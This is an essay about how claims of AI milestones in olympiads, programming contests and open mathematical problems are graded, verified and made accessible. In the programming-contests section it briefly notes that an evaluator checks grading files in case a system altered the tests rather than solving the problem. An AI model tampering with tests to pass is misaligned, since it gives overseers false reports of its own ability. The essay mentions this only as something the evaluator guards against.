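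Fine-tuning, or further training for a narrower purpose, is harder to classify. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines GPT-5 fine-tuned on SAT mathematics, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The same network would handle every task and could explain what it was doing, so it would count as unified under the question's wording. It might also be worse than before at unrelated tasks. The critic accepts that other readers may see unstated requirements in the question, but this reading of the text seems correct to me. The clause excludes a collection of separate specialist systems but allows a single network fine-tuned on every listed task.

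The number of models in an entry is a poor guide to how specialised it is. A better test is which problems it could still attempt if one model were removed. The 2024 olympiad entry was an ensemble, combining the answers of two specialist models, and without AlphaGeometry 2 it could not have attempted the geometry problem. OpenAI's entry at the 2025 informatics olympiad was also an ensemble, but the company said that it consisted of general-purpose reasoning models and that it had trained none of them specifically for the contest. Each of those models could attempt every problem.

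### Output or generality?

On one view, people should judge a result by its output alone, whether the system is specialised or general. A mathematician can use a proof whatever produced it, and outputs are easier to inspect than the inside of a company's system. Despite OpenAI's emphasis on general methods, Brown told Sequoia Capital that narrow AI can far surpass general AI in some domains, and that a general system working with a narrow one for formal mathematics could be better than the general one alone.

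The opposing view is that the tests were meant to sample a system's general ability. Exploring a 1984 video game has little practical use, but the game was on the list because a system that could learn it, hold a conversation and pass an exam would probably be able to do many other things too. That inference fails when a system is trained specifically for the tests, because the fine-tuned GPT-5 could pass all four without being any more useful elsewhere.

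I think the answer depends on whether the milestone is a task or a kind of system. "Gold at the IMO" is a task, so a specialised prover should count unless the milestone's wording excludes it, and the report of the result should mention the specialisation. For "weakly general AI", forecasters were asked when a certain kind of system would exist, and combined results from separate specialised systems wouldn't show that it does.

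### Wordings that outsiders can check

The same system has to take every test, so the version must be named. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) shows how easily versions are confused. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of the arrival of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, without defining it or offering a test. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came out within days, but a stronger internal model had found it, and Astra had formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Yet in its own table, Astra's entry for Turing's test is "Prior GPT evidence", which is evidence about earlier models.

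Three possible rules treat the borderline cases differently:

| System | One fixed version takes every test | One network makes every decision | No part is specialised for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model with a chess engine, in a milestone that includes chess | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Router that picks among specialists | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Router between a fast and a slow general model | Passes | Fails | Passes |
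| General model fine-tuned on the listed tests | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ensemble of general models | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The rule in the last column comes closest to what people usually mean by generality, but only the developer knows whether a system meets it. An organiser can check the first rule by giving every test to the same frozen system, but that rule excludes almost nothing. The rule based on the number of networks excludes two harmless designs and admits the fine-tuned model.

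A longer list of tasks is a somewhat better test of generality, although a developer can prepare for any list it has read. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, two writers on AI, proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

It is harder to prepare for tasks that the organiser draws after the developer has handed over a fixed version. Suppose the pool holds 100 kinds of task and a developer has built good subsystems for 20 of them. If the organiser draws three at random, the chance that the subsystems cover all three is

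```
(20/100) × (19/99) × (18/98) ≈ 0.7%
```

With subsystems for 50 of the 100 kinds of task, the chance is about 12%. The organiser doesn't have to inspect the system or decide what "unified" means. The test would not detect a system with a separate specialist for each of the 100 kinds. Such a system would do much of what people wanted a general one for, but it might not be able to handle tasks outside the 100.

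## Who has to grade the result?

Even when an organiser draws the tasks at random, somebody has to mark the answers. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers to the 2025 mathematical olympiad, and the contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's. Both companies' systems scored 35 points, so the distinction between OpenAI's self-graded result and Google DeepMind's certified one matters only if official marking establishes something that OpenAI's markers could not. People who had been at the olympiad disagreed about whether the coordinators' marking counted as official.

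### Closing night in 2025

About two months before the contest, the IMO emailed OpenAI about taking part in a version of the exam written in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and its researcher Noam Brown said nobody had offered it an alternative in English. Willison's post about Luong and Lockhart's announcement quotes Brown and also includes a rather different account from Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The email is consistent with Joseph Myers's belief that the organisers had been ready to supply official Lean statements.

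OpenAI therefore never entered the olympiad. It tried its model on the problems anyway, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), and announced the score on 19 July, at about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, where the olympiad was taking place. The grader sragavan99 recalls an AI company making an announcement within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the dinner after the ceremony, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

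The grader, a volunteer at the contest, names neither company, though the timing of the announcement points to OpenAI. In the post, the grader complains that the students deserved the attention for much longer than an hour and that the early announcement set off a rush among competitors.

Brown said that an IMO board member had asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. Hassabis said the board had asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the praise they deserved. Google DeepMind held its announcement until Monday 21 July, when it had permission.

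According to a second-hand account that spread online that weekend, the requested delay was a week after the closing ceremony. The same account claimed that OpenAI announced its result before the ceremony, which Brown and the grader both contradict, so it is weak evidence that the organisers asked for a week. Brown and Hassabis could both be right if the organisers made the longer request only to companies that had arranged official marking.

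A longer delay would have helped the marking as well as the students. With a week, coordinators could have read the machines' proofs at their desks and consulted colleagues. But once one company announced its score, the others had a reason to want their marks that same evening.

### Official marks and official marking

Google DeepMind published its score with a confirmation from the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who added that graders found most of the solutions easy to follow (Google DeepMind, 2025). Hassabis described this as the first official gold-level grading of an AI system. IT-Online repeated the company's assurance that coordinators had used the same criteria as for students.

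The grader called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". Coordinators normally agree students' marks with a team leader and discuss them with colleagues to keep them consistent. Asking a couple of coordinators for an opinion skips both steps. Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American, also called both companies' medals unofficial.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a coordinator can apply the official criteria to a proof without going through the official procedure. Dolinar's confirmation means that the IMO's president endorsed the score, however the coordinators arrived at it. A forecasting question that requires marking by IMO coordinators would therefore still resolve as yes for Gemini. The case for yes is much weaker if the question requires the procedure used for students, part of which could not have taken place because a machine has no team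 leader to argue for it.

After grading, students' scores on each problem also go on a public scoreboard, including zeros, but an AI company could choose not to announce a poor score. The contest apparently had no formal rules for AI entries that year.

Myers had proposed a stricter standard in June 2025, before the contest, in a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025). The coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem would also mark the machine's. If the system made several attempts, it would have to choose for itself which ones to submit for marking. Its solutions could be no longer than a human might write. The length limit could have mattered in 2025, since some of OpenAI's proofs were five to ten pages long, as Alexander Wei explained in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025).

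Official markers are most useful when a solution is incomplete. A complete proof earns 7 points from any competent marker, but the value of an unfinished one depends on the marking scheme. Myers warned that partial credit on Problems 3 and 6 is usually hard to get, and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. ByteDance's certified score of 30 included 2 points for an unfinished solution. A marker without the scheme could easily have given that work 1 point or 3.

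OpenAI claimed no partial credit. Its three markers worked independently and settled each score only when all three agreed, and OpenAI then published the proofs. Readers who went through several of them online found them valid, though oddly written. Still, 35 points was exactly the gold cut-off, so one lost point would have meant silver. Suppose a stricter marker had a 5% chance of taking a point off each accepted proof. The chance that all five proofs kept full marks would be

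```
0.95^5 ≈ 77%
```

With a 2% chance per proof, it would be about 90%. Leniency too slight to notice in a single proof can therefore decide the medal. The published proofs make a serious error unlikely, but they can't show that the official markers would have agreed on every point.

### What a marker can't see

Suppose two companies hand in the same proof, word for word. One company's model found it alone. At the other, an engineer noticed that the model was stuck and typed in the key idea. A coordinator grading the scripts has to give both 7 points.

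Dolinar acknowledged this limit when he said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods or whether anybody could reproduce the results. A program that checks Lean proofs has the same limit, since it can confirm that a proof is valid but can't determine who thought of it.

Certifying that a proof is correct is different from certifying how it was produced. In 2025, Google DeepMind had its proofs certified as correct and OpenAI did not, but neither company had its model's working conditions certified. The public has OpenAI's word that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools, and Google's word that Gemini kept to the time limit. Someone who distrusts companies' accounts of their own tests has as much reason to doubt Google's description of the run as OpenAI's.

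"Certified gold" can mislead readers into thinking the IMO approved the whole performance, when its coordinators approved five proofs. For a milestone such as "gold at the IMO without human help", an official mark establishes the gold but not the absence of human help.

Blaming the IMO for not inspecting the machines would be unreasonable. Its regulations commit it to encouraging gifted young people, fostering friendships among mathematicians, sharing information about teaching and promoting mathematics. Auditing a data centre on another continent would add a lot to that work, and the olympiad relies on volunteers.

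DeepSeek's gold-level claim in late 2025 was weaker than either of these results, because the company graded its own model on that year's olympiad problems, months after the exam. The timing is a bigger problem than the self-grading. If the proofs are public, an independent mathematician can mark them again. But a result obtained after the solutions are available depends on the developer's assurance that the model was not trained on them.

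### Programming contests

Programs are easier to grade than proofs. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the university programming contest, an automatic judge accepted solutions to all 12 problems from an OpenAI system and to 10 from a version of Gemini, so there was little room to disagree about the scores.

OpenAI said that the organisers had supervised its entry, and Google said that Gemini had competed remotely under their guidance. The judge's records can confirm when each program arrived, which programs passed and how many failures came before them. Outsiders depend largely on the companies to know how many other programs the system wrote and threw away, how much computing it used and whether an engineer contributed to the code, because the records don't cover these facts.

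The same separation applies to OpenAI's sixth place at the 2025 informatics olympiad. The judge could enforce the limit on submissions and award partial credit by a fixed rule, but OpenAI ran the models itself, so nobody could tell from the score who or what had written the programs.

An outside evaluator can fill some of this gap by running the models. Vals AI does this with informatics olympiad problems from three years, six problems a year. After each run, it checks that the grading files are unchanged, in case the system altered the tests instead of solving the problem. A program that fails to compile scores zero. Vals AI averages the six scores for each year and then averages the three yearly results.

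Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.89%. The organisers released the 2026 problems only after the developers had trained these models, so the perfect scores for that year can't come from memorised solutions.

These results are neither certified nor self-graded. No olympiad official approved them, so they can't meet a milestone that requires official marks. But Vals AI started the runs itself and controlled the software around the models, so it knows more about how they produced their answers than the IMO knew about how Gemini produced its proofs.

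Evaluators also have to make choices that affect the score. On 13 of the 18 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 used all 128,000 of its allowed output tokens on reasoning before writing any code, and Vals AI's software then let it continue. An evaluator who treated the cut-off as final would have recorded zeros for those problems. Neither choice is dishonest, but the evaluator should report which one they made when publishing the score.

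### Perfect scores in Shanghai

By July 2026 the mathematical olympiad seems to have had firmer arrangements for AI. RedNote described a strict ban on human intervention, in addition to the deadline and the official marking. According to The Standard, the company claimed the first perfect score by a language model "under the IMO's official judging process". That wording excludes any earlier perfect score that a developer marked itself.

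These details come from a news agency and from a company with an interest in promoting its perfect score. They are more specific than anything the public learned about official marking in 2025, but a statement from the IMO would be better evidence. This is especially true for Huawei's result, because RedNote's description of the rules doesn't establish that Huawei's solutions went through the same process, although both companies reported 42 points in the same week.

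Companies received the problems only after the exam, so they could not leak solutions to students who were still working. But this made it harder to rule out outside help for the machine, because 666 contestants had already seen the problems and many were probably discussing their solutions. The deadline was not disclosed, so it is unclear whether it was short enough to limit the opportunity for such help. A ban on intervention also works only if it is enforced, and RedNote did not say whether anybody from the IMO watched the run.

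The announcements again came quickly. Chen reported RedNote's score on Wednesday 22 July, two days after the olympiad ended. That gave the seven students who scored full marks more time in the news than their 2025 predecessors had, but less than a week.

### An olympiad track written for machines

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a contest in which secondary-school students build machine-learning programs. In August 2026, it held a separate track for AI systems alongside its student event in Astana, Kazakhstan. The IOAI's rules address nearly every complaint people had made about the 2025 mathematical olympiad.

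Each system had six hours on 4 August and six hours on 6 August, with three problems each day. It received the problems when the students' round began. The system wrote code on its developer's computers, with no limit on the hardware, and submitted it to Kaggle. Kaggle ran every entry on the same kind of machine, with one graphics processor. A system could submit up to 50 times per problem, and each submission was supposed to run in under 30 minutes.

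People could only start the system. IOAI's *AI Model Track*, a page of answers for entrants, adds that they had to use a short starting prompt written by the organisers. If the system stopped, an operator could enter a second standard prompt telling it to continue. Because the organisers wrote both prompts, nobody could add a hint such as "use induction" after reading the problem. Operators could watch the output and restart a service that had failed, but they could not correct, debug or improve anything, and the system had to submit its own answers.

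Developers also had to declare whether the system had used the internet, search tools, outside libraries, several agents, private tools or human-written prompts and scaffolds. None of these was generally forbidden, but the declaration also covered disallowed libraries. The organisers expected figures for time, dollar cost and tokens, partly to break ties on quality. Within 30 minutes of the end of each day, the system had to write a short technical report on each problem.

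For verification, developers had to send the jury confidential records of both sessions. These included the model's timestamped inputs and outputs, its tool calls, the work of any helper agents and the prompts that people had written. The organisers could check compliance with some rules from their own records, but relied on what the developers sent for others.

| Rule or figure | Organisers' own evidence | What they need from the developer |
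|---|---|---|
| 50 submissions per problem | Kaggle's count | Nothing |
| Six-hour window | Kaggle's submission times | Nothing |
| Score of the submitted code | Kaggle's run on standard hardware | Nothing |
| No human help after the start | Submission times to compare with the session records | Complete and honest session records |
| Internet, tools and scaffold | Little beyond the submitted code | A declaration and session records |
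| Cost and tokens | None | The developer's figures |

Comparing the two sets of records makes tampering harder to hide. A system could make up to 300 submissions across the six problems, and Kaggle would have the code and arrival time of each one. A developer who edited the session records afterwards would have to keep them consistent with Kaggle's. But the comparison would not reveal that the developer had deleted an engineer's message if the deletion affected nothing else, so the jury still had to trust the developer to some extent.

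As a further safeguard, the rules reserve awards for open-weight or publicly accessible models whose results the jury can reproduce. A developer could enter one internal model, but the organisers would rank it only for reference. The best system could therefore finish without a medal while a weaker one took gold, so a bet on "the best AI at the olympiad" might have a different winner from a bet on "the AI that won gold".

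Reproducing a result can be difficult because the same system can do well in one run and badly in the next. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving each of three tasks, and it solved all three during the contest. If the jury reruns it once on each task, the chance that it solves all three again is 0.8³, or about 51%, so an honest entry would fail this test almost half the time. The jury would need to rerun the system several times or allow for chance, and would also have to account for any changes the company had made to its public model since the contest.

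The page for entrants describes eligibility differently. It offers medals to systems whose scores the jury has verified and whose developers let their names appear, and it does not mention excluding internal models. A company that read only that page could reasonably have expected a medal for an unreleased model.

IOAI did not allow the silent withdrawal that Tao had imagined. But after developers saw their scores, they had 48 hours to choose whether to appear under their own name or a pseudonym, and those who chose a pseudonym could not receive a medal. A poor score would still appear on the leaderboard, but readers might not know whose it was.

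The entry rules still allow organisations to select results. Each organisation could enter three systems, and in companies with more than 500 employees, each department under its own vice-president counted as a separate organisation. A company with five such departments could enter 15 systems, put its name to the best and leave the other 14 under pseudonyms. Each organisation could enter one system free and extra ones cost €25,000 each, so a non-sponsor would pay €250,000 for the ten extra systems. That would deter a university laboratory but is a small sum for a leading AI company.

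Each developer could also nominate a representative to the jury, subject to approval, and sponsors could enter a second system free. Having developers' representatives on the jury looks like a conflict of interest, though olympiads have long worked in a similar way, since the IMO's jury consists of the team leaders. IOAI left binding decisions to its scientific committee and board, and only the jury members assigned to verification could see the confidential records.

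In the AI track, the organisers divide each system's score on a task by the best AI score on that task and then rank the entries by percentile. If the best system scores 0.60 and another scores 0.45, the second gets 75% of the credit. If the best system had scored 0.90, the same 0.45 would have earned 50%. A gold medal therefore means that a system did well against the other AI systems that entered, and it doesn't show whether AI would have won gold among the students. IOAI reserved any comparison with humans for itself.

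The rules also state that taking part, ranking or publication "shall not constitute certification" of a model. The wording is partly legal protection, but it also fairly describes what a jury can know about a system from two days of competition. The timetable allowed up to six weeks after the olympiad for further submissions, the jury's checks and the board's approval, whereas some graders in 2025 had been offered a single evening. IOAI also promised to publish the tasks and data within six weeks so that anyone could try other models on them.

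## Does a result count if nobody outside can use the system?

The IOAI's rules reserve medals for systems whose results the jury can reproduce, so an internal model can beat every other entrant and still not win a medal. People who set other milestones rarely specify whether outsiders must be able to use the system. "AI can win gold at the IMO" may mean that such a system exists, perhaps only inside one company, or that people can obtain one. The statement became true in July 2025 if existence is enough, but if access is necessary, the date depends on what counts as access, because a developer can give a model to chosen testers, sell it by subscription or let anyone download it.

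### OpenAI's olympiad model

OpenAI called its 2025 olympiad model experimental. The company said that the model's techniques would carry forward but that "nothing with this level of capability will be released for a while", and Alexander Wei said the wait would be several months. The news report *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* suggested that the run had probably needed too much computing for a consumer product, but this is a guess because OpenAI never published the amount.

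GPT-5 came out the following month, but it was a different model. When Balunovic and colleagues gave it 32 tries at each problem, it averaged 16 points out of 42; the experimental model had scored 35. Later OpenAI models also seem to have fallen short for a while. Wizwand's table *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* lists GPT-5 Pro at 28.6% and GPT-5.2 Thinking at 35.7% on the advanced part of this test of olympiad-style proofs. OpenAI's olympiad model isn't in the table, but the Google model that matched its olympiad score got 65.7%.

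After the contest, outsiders got GPT-5 to solve the same five olympiad problems by running it in Huang and Yang's checking loop. In July 2026 a newer public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored full marks on that year's olympiad paper in two unofficial tests. The public therefore obtained the same level of performance from other models, but these tests did not involve the experimental model itself.

### Google's faster variation

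On 1 August 2025, eleven days after announcing its gold-level score, Google added Deep Think to its Gemini app. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, first wrote that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now available to subscribers, then corrected himself and said they were getting a faster variation of it (Willison, 2025).

Google's announcement, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, confirms this. It rates the subscribers' version at bronze level on the 2025 olympiad problems, based on internal evaluations. The gold-level model took hours on hard problems, and Google shared it with "a small group of mathematicians and academics". Subscribers paid $249.99 a month for the bronze-level version, according to VentureBeat's *Google releases Olympiad medal-winning Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI publicly*. Late that year, the Independent reported that Ultra subscribers could use DeepMind's model,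 and a reader could easily have missed the difference between the two versions.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives Google's internal score for the public version as 61%, or about 26 points out of 42. Google hasn't said how much of the nine-point drop came from shorter thinking time and how much from other changes to the model.

Google paid for Epoch AI's evaluation but left editorial control to Epoch. Epoch also ran the public version of Deep Think ten times on each of two problems from the 2024 olympiad, the snail problem and the hard Problem 6 that AlphaProof had solved. Deep Think never solved either, although both had been public long enough that they could have appeared in its training data. In four of the ten runs on the snail problem, it gave the correct answer of three attempts, but its reasoning was wrong every time. Only Google and the mathematicians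 it chose could find out whether the gold-level version would have done better.

### o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a model with that name on 16 April 2025. Two outside organisations soon tested the released model, ARC Prize on the same kind of grid puzzles as before and Epoch AI on FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

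| Test | o3-preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private puzzles | 76% and 88%, at two levels of computing | 41% at the low setting, 53% at medium |
| FrontierMath | About 10% and 25%, under different settings | About 10% |

Both models were tested on the same semi-private set of 100 puzzles, so the test set can't explain the ARC gap. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model at its medium setting returned no answer to seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still 16 points below the preview's cheaper run. At the high setting, the released model answered only 37 puzzles. ARC Prize did not treat its 82% accuracy on those as a score, because answers to easier puzzles tended to come back first.

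The rest of the gap came from a mix of compute and model version. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that users could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released model directly on the puzzles. Outsiders could not run the preview with less computing or the released model with more, so they could not tell how many points each change accounted for.

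The FrontierMath gap is easier to explain. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates Epoch AI's result to 18 April, two days after the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why that result differed from OpenAI's 25%: better software around the model, more compute, or a different set of problems, since OpenAI used 180 and Epoch AI used 290.

The change of problems does not by itself explain the difference in scores. Solving about 10% of 290 problems means solving about 29. Even if Epoch AI's larger collection still contained all 180 original problems, all 29 solved problems were among them, and o3 could also solve the ten problems Epoch AI had since made public, its score would be 39 out of 180, or 22%.

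OpenAI's December figures suggest that its score was higher than Epoch AI's because of how it ran the model. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. If the preview scored about 10% under ordinary settings, extra computing, possibly with better software, could explain the whole gap. The changes of model and problems may each have had a small effect, or their effects may have cancelled out.

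A later case was easier to interpret because the model stayed the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 video games with ARC Prize's own software and at 99.9% with OpenAI's, so the 37-point difference came from the software.

### How long the public waited for olympiad gold

How long it takes a public system to match a private result depends on what counts as a match. All the figures below are measured from July 2025, when OpenAI and Google announced their scores.

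| Standard for a match | Public system that met it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the same five problems, with outside software and hints | Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's loop | Under three weeks |
| Beats Google's gold-level model on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 76.7% against 65.7% | At most eight months |
| Earns a gold-level score on a new olympiad, unofficially marked | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | At most twelve months |

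The public could buy access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the 2025 contest. If outside software is allowed, people already had the model they needed when the companies announced their private results, and lacked only the program to run it in. But the first version of that program relied on hints, so this is the weakest of the three matches.

The eight-month figure is based on the date of Wizwand's entries, March 2026, but Gemini 3 Deep Think may have reached that level earlier. The table also doesn't show whether subscribers could use the exact configuration that was tested. In the table's overall scores, which include easier problems, DeepSeek-Math-V2 is ahead of Google's gold-level system, 80.2% to 76.7%.

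Twelve months is also a maximum, because a new olympiad takes place only once a year. A public model that became good enough in January could not have been tested on fresh olympiad problems until July. The gold score for DeepSeek V4 Flash is the least certain in the group, since Cline may have combined its best marks from several runs.

The delay was similar on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced a score of 25% for o3, and just over seven months later subscribers could use the public version of Deep Think, which scored 29% on the main problem set. The comparison is rough because the problem sets differed and Deep Think could search the web.

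People who want a model they can download may wait longer. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems 24 hours to work on ten research problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The system built on Kimi K3, a downloadable model, spent about $2,000, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, so it was at least ten months behind on this kind of work. In May 2026, Epoch AI had measured a lag of only about four months on general tests.

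### What access makes possible

Tests contain mistakes, and correcting them may mean running the models again. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a faulty problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on that tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a much larger revision in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An outsider can run a public model on the corrected version, but only OpenAI could test o3-preview, which is not public.

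Access also helps people check whether a model has seen the answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, has the problems and solutions apart from a holdout set. According to the later Deep Think evaluation, OpenAI has solutions to 247 of the 300 problems in the main set, but not to the other 53. A model that really can solve a quarter of such problems should get about 13 of the 53 right. If it gets only five, there is reason to suspect that answers to the 247 leaked into its training. None of this shows that OpenAI misused the solutions. Epoch AI can run this comparison independently only if it can use the model.

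People without access to the problems are even worse off. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* asks whether a future model's score of 60% would show research-level reasoning or just that more of the problems were unexpectedly simple. Someone without access could only wait for the model's release and try it on a few problems of their own.

Outside access also matters for a practical reason. Someone who asks whether AI can check a proof usually has a proof to check, and a model on a company's private computers can't help them. Even a public release may be of limited use. Deep Think subscribers got a fixed number of prompts a day. Google also offered no programming interface at first, so Epoch AI had to enter its FrontierMath problems into the app by hand.

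### What an access rule leaves out

A private system's abilities are real, and its owner can use them. If a company keeps a strong mathematical model for its own research, a rule that requires public access counts no progress until the company sells something similar. The decision to sell depends on running costs, competitors and demand, which have little to do with whether the system can prove theorems. If two companies built equally good systems on the same day but only one sold access, the rule would count only that company's system.

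An access rule is also stricter than necessary if its purpose is to stop false claims, because outsiders can test a private model. ARC Prize tested o3-preview about four months before OpenAI released the full o3 model. The organiser can then publish the evidence, as First Proof did with its problems, solutions, source code, referee reports, costs and system logs. For a milestone about what is technically possible, such a test seems enough. A milestone about what mathematicians or schools can do with AI should require a model that is available to them and set a maximum price.

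A reader can check a published proof without access to the system that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems, 42% of them with complete proofs in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that only ten came with the prompts used. The missing prompts don't make the other proofs less valid, but they matter more for OpenAI's success rate, about 9% of the 4,000 problems it tried. That rate also depends on some 3,600 failures, which readers can't check from the published successes.

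## When people and AI both work on an open problem, who solved it?

Unlike exam questions, open problems in mathematics have no fixed wording or time limit, and mathematicians may use any book, computer or colleague that helps. When they use AI, people also choose a problem worth trying, write the prompts, decide when to stop, check the answer and write it up. A ban on human intervention can make sense in a chess match, but in research it would exclude much of the ordinary work.

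In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a fast method for finding the minimum of a function. For 42 years nobody could prove that it always settles at a minimum instead of oscillating around it forever. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, put the question to ChatGPT in October 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept giving wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each attempt and included the correct parts in the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result took a few more days.

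Even if every step of that proof had come from the model, Ryu would still have chosen which steps to keep. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, had similar difficulty deciding whom to credit for an idea when his team worked with two systems built on Google's Gemini. The systems' proof of a simple case showed the team how a general argument should go. The team sketched that argument, and the AI filled in the details.

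### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom's website, ErdosProblems.com, lists more than a thousand of the unsolved problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, GPT-5 found existing papers that solved several of the problems marked open, and OpenAI staff incorrectly announced that GPT-5 had solved them.

The searches were useful. Scientific American reports that Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and got a reference to a solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The mistake was to assume that nobody had ever solved the problems the website listed as "open". For example, a passing remark in a 1981 paper answered Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realised that they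 had answered a question Erdős had asked.

Terence Tao set up a public wiki to record what AI had contributed to each problem. It separates full solutions from partial ones, and new solutions from literature searches and from joint work by people and AI. In joint work, AI may extend somebody's partial solution, prove a key step, or only write code and draw pictures for a paper whose mathematics is human. AI tools helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved in the months after October 2025, mostly by searching the literature.

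Original solutions followed. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a Lean proof by Harmonic's Aristotle as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution found. A person then wrote a readable version with a lot of help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand. Nature reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI system solved a problem Erdős had posed 80 years earlier.

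A list of successes doesn't show how often AI fails. To measure that, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, on 700 problems marked as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, give the results:

| Stage | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia tried | 700 |
| Aletheia returned a possibly correct answer | 212 |
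| Mathematicians could mark the answer right or wrong | 200 |
| The answer was technically correct | 63 |
| It also answered the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| It was new, as far as anyone could tell | 4 |

The other nine of the 13 were already in the literature. Aletheia had looked up five of them and apparently rediscovered the other four. Only two of the four new answers solved the whole problem, and the experts thought none of the four was enough for a research paper. The success rate for new answers was about 0.6%, although Google later used a much stronger model.

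The 50 answers that were correct but didn't solve the intended problem generally relied on a reading that made the problem trivial, and checking them in Lean wouldn't have revealed this. The new answers could also stop counting as new if somebody finds an older solution, as had already happened with several AI results. One of those results was for Problem 397, which was almost identical to a question in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

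### Ten unpublished problems

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten questions that eleven mathematicians chose from their own research. The mathematicians had proved the answers, in at most five pages each, but had not published them, which made literature searches much less useful. They released the questions on 5 February and the solutions at the end of 13 February. A later round, in October 2026, compared five systems.

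The rules for the first round of First Proof required the AI to work autonomously, without relying on people for any mathematical idea or for help in isolating the core of a problem. But Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers did not enforce rules or grade the answers. Each team decided for itself what "autonomous" allowed.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, disclose the following:

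| | OpenAI's internal model | Google's Aletheia |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that held up | Five: Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | Six: Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |
| Doubtful or withdrawn | Problem 2, first thought correct, was wrong | Two of seven experts rejected the proof of Problem 8 |
| Help while working | Staff suggested retrying promising strategies and asked for clarification after expert feedback | None |
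| Choice of answer | People picked the best of a few attempts on some problems | People picked between two runs |

If Problem 8 counts, the two companies together solved every problem except 1 and 3. GPT-5.2 Pro, a public model, had already solved two of the ten, Problems 9 and 10, in the organisers' trials.

Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* argues that the help OpenAI gave its model was strictly against the rules. The argument is convincing where OpenAI suggested strategies, because even if the model had thought of a strategy first, somebody had to recognise that it was worth another try. Asking for a clearer explanation is less serious, and Google's team thought such a request could be compatible with autonomy if it contained no mathematics. OpenAI published examples meant to simulate its conversations with the model, so readers can't tell exactly how much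 help the model had with each proof. The model was also still in training, and later versions solved problems that earlier ones had not.

Google's entry meets the rule against mathematical help, but choosing between two runs improved its score. One run solved four problems and the other solved five, including the disputed Problem 8. Google's team admitted using its own expertise to choose, and warned that expert selection can give a "potentially huge performance advantage". The team also chose the experts who judged the proofs, so the score of six was self-graded. The experts largely agreed about the mathematics in the proof for Problem 8 but disagreed about whether the proof's vague passages needed more than minor revisions.

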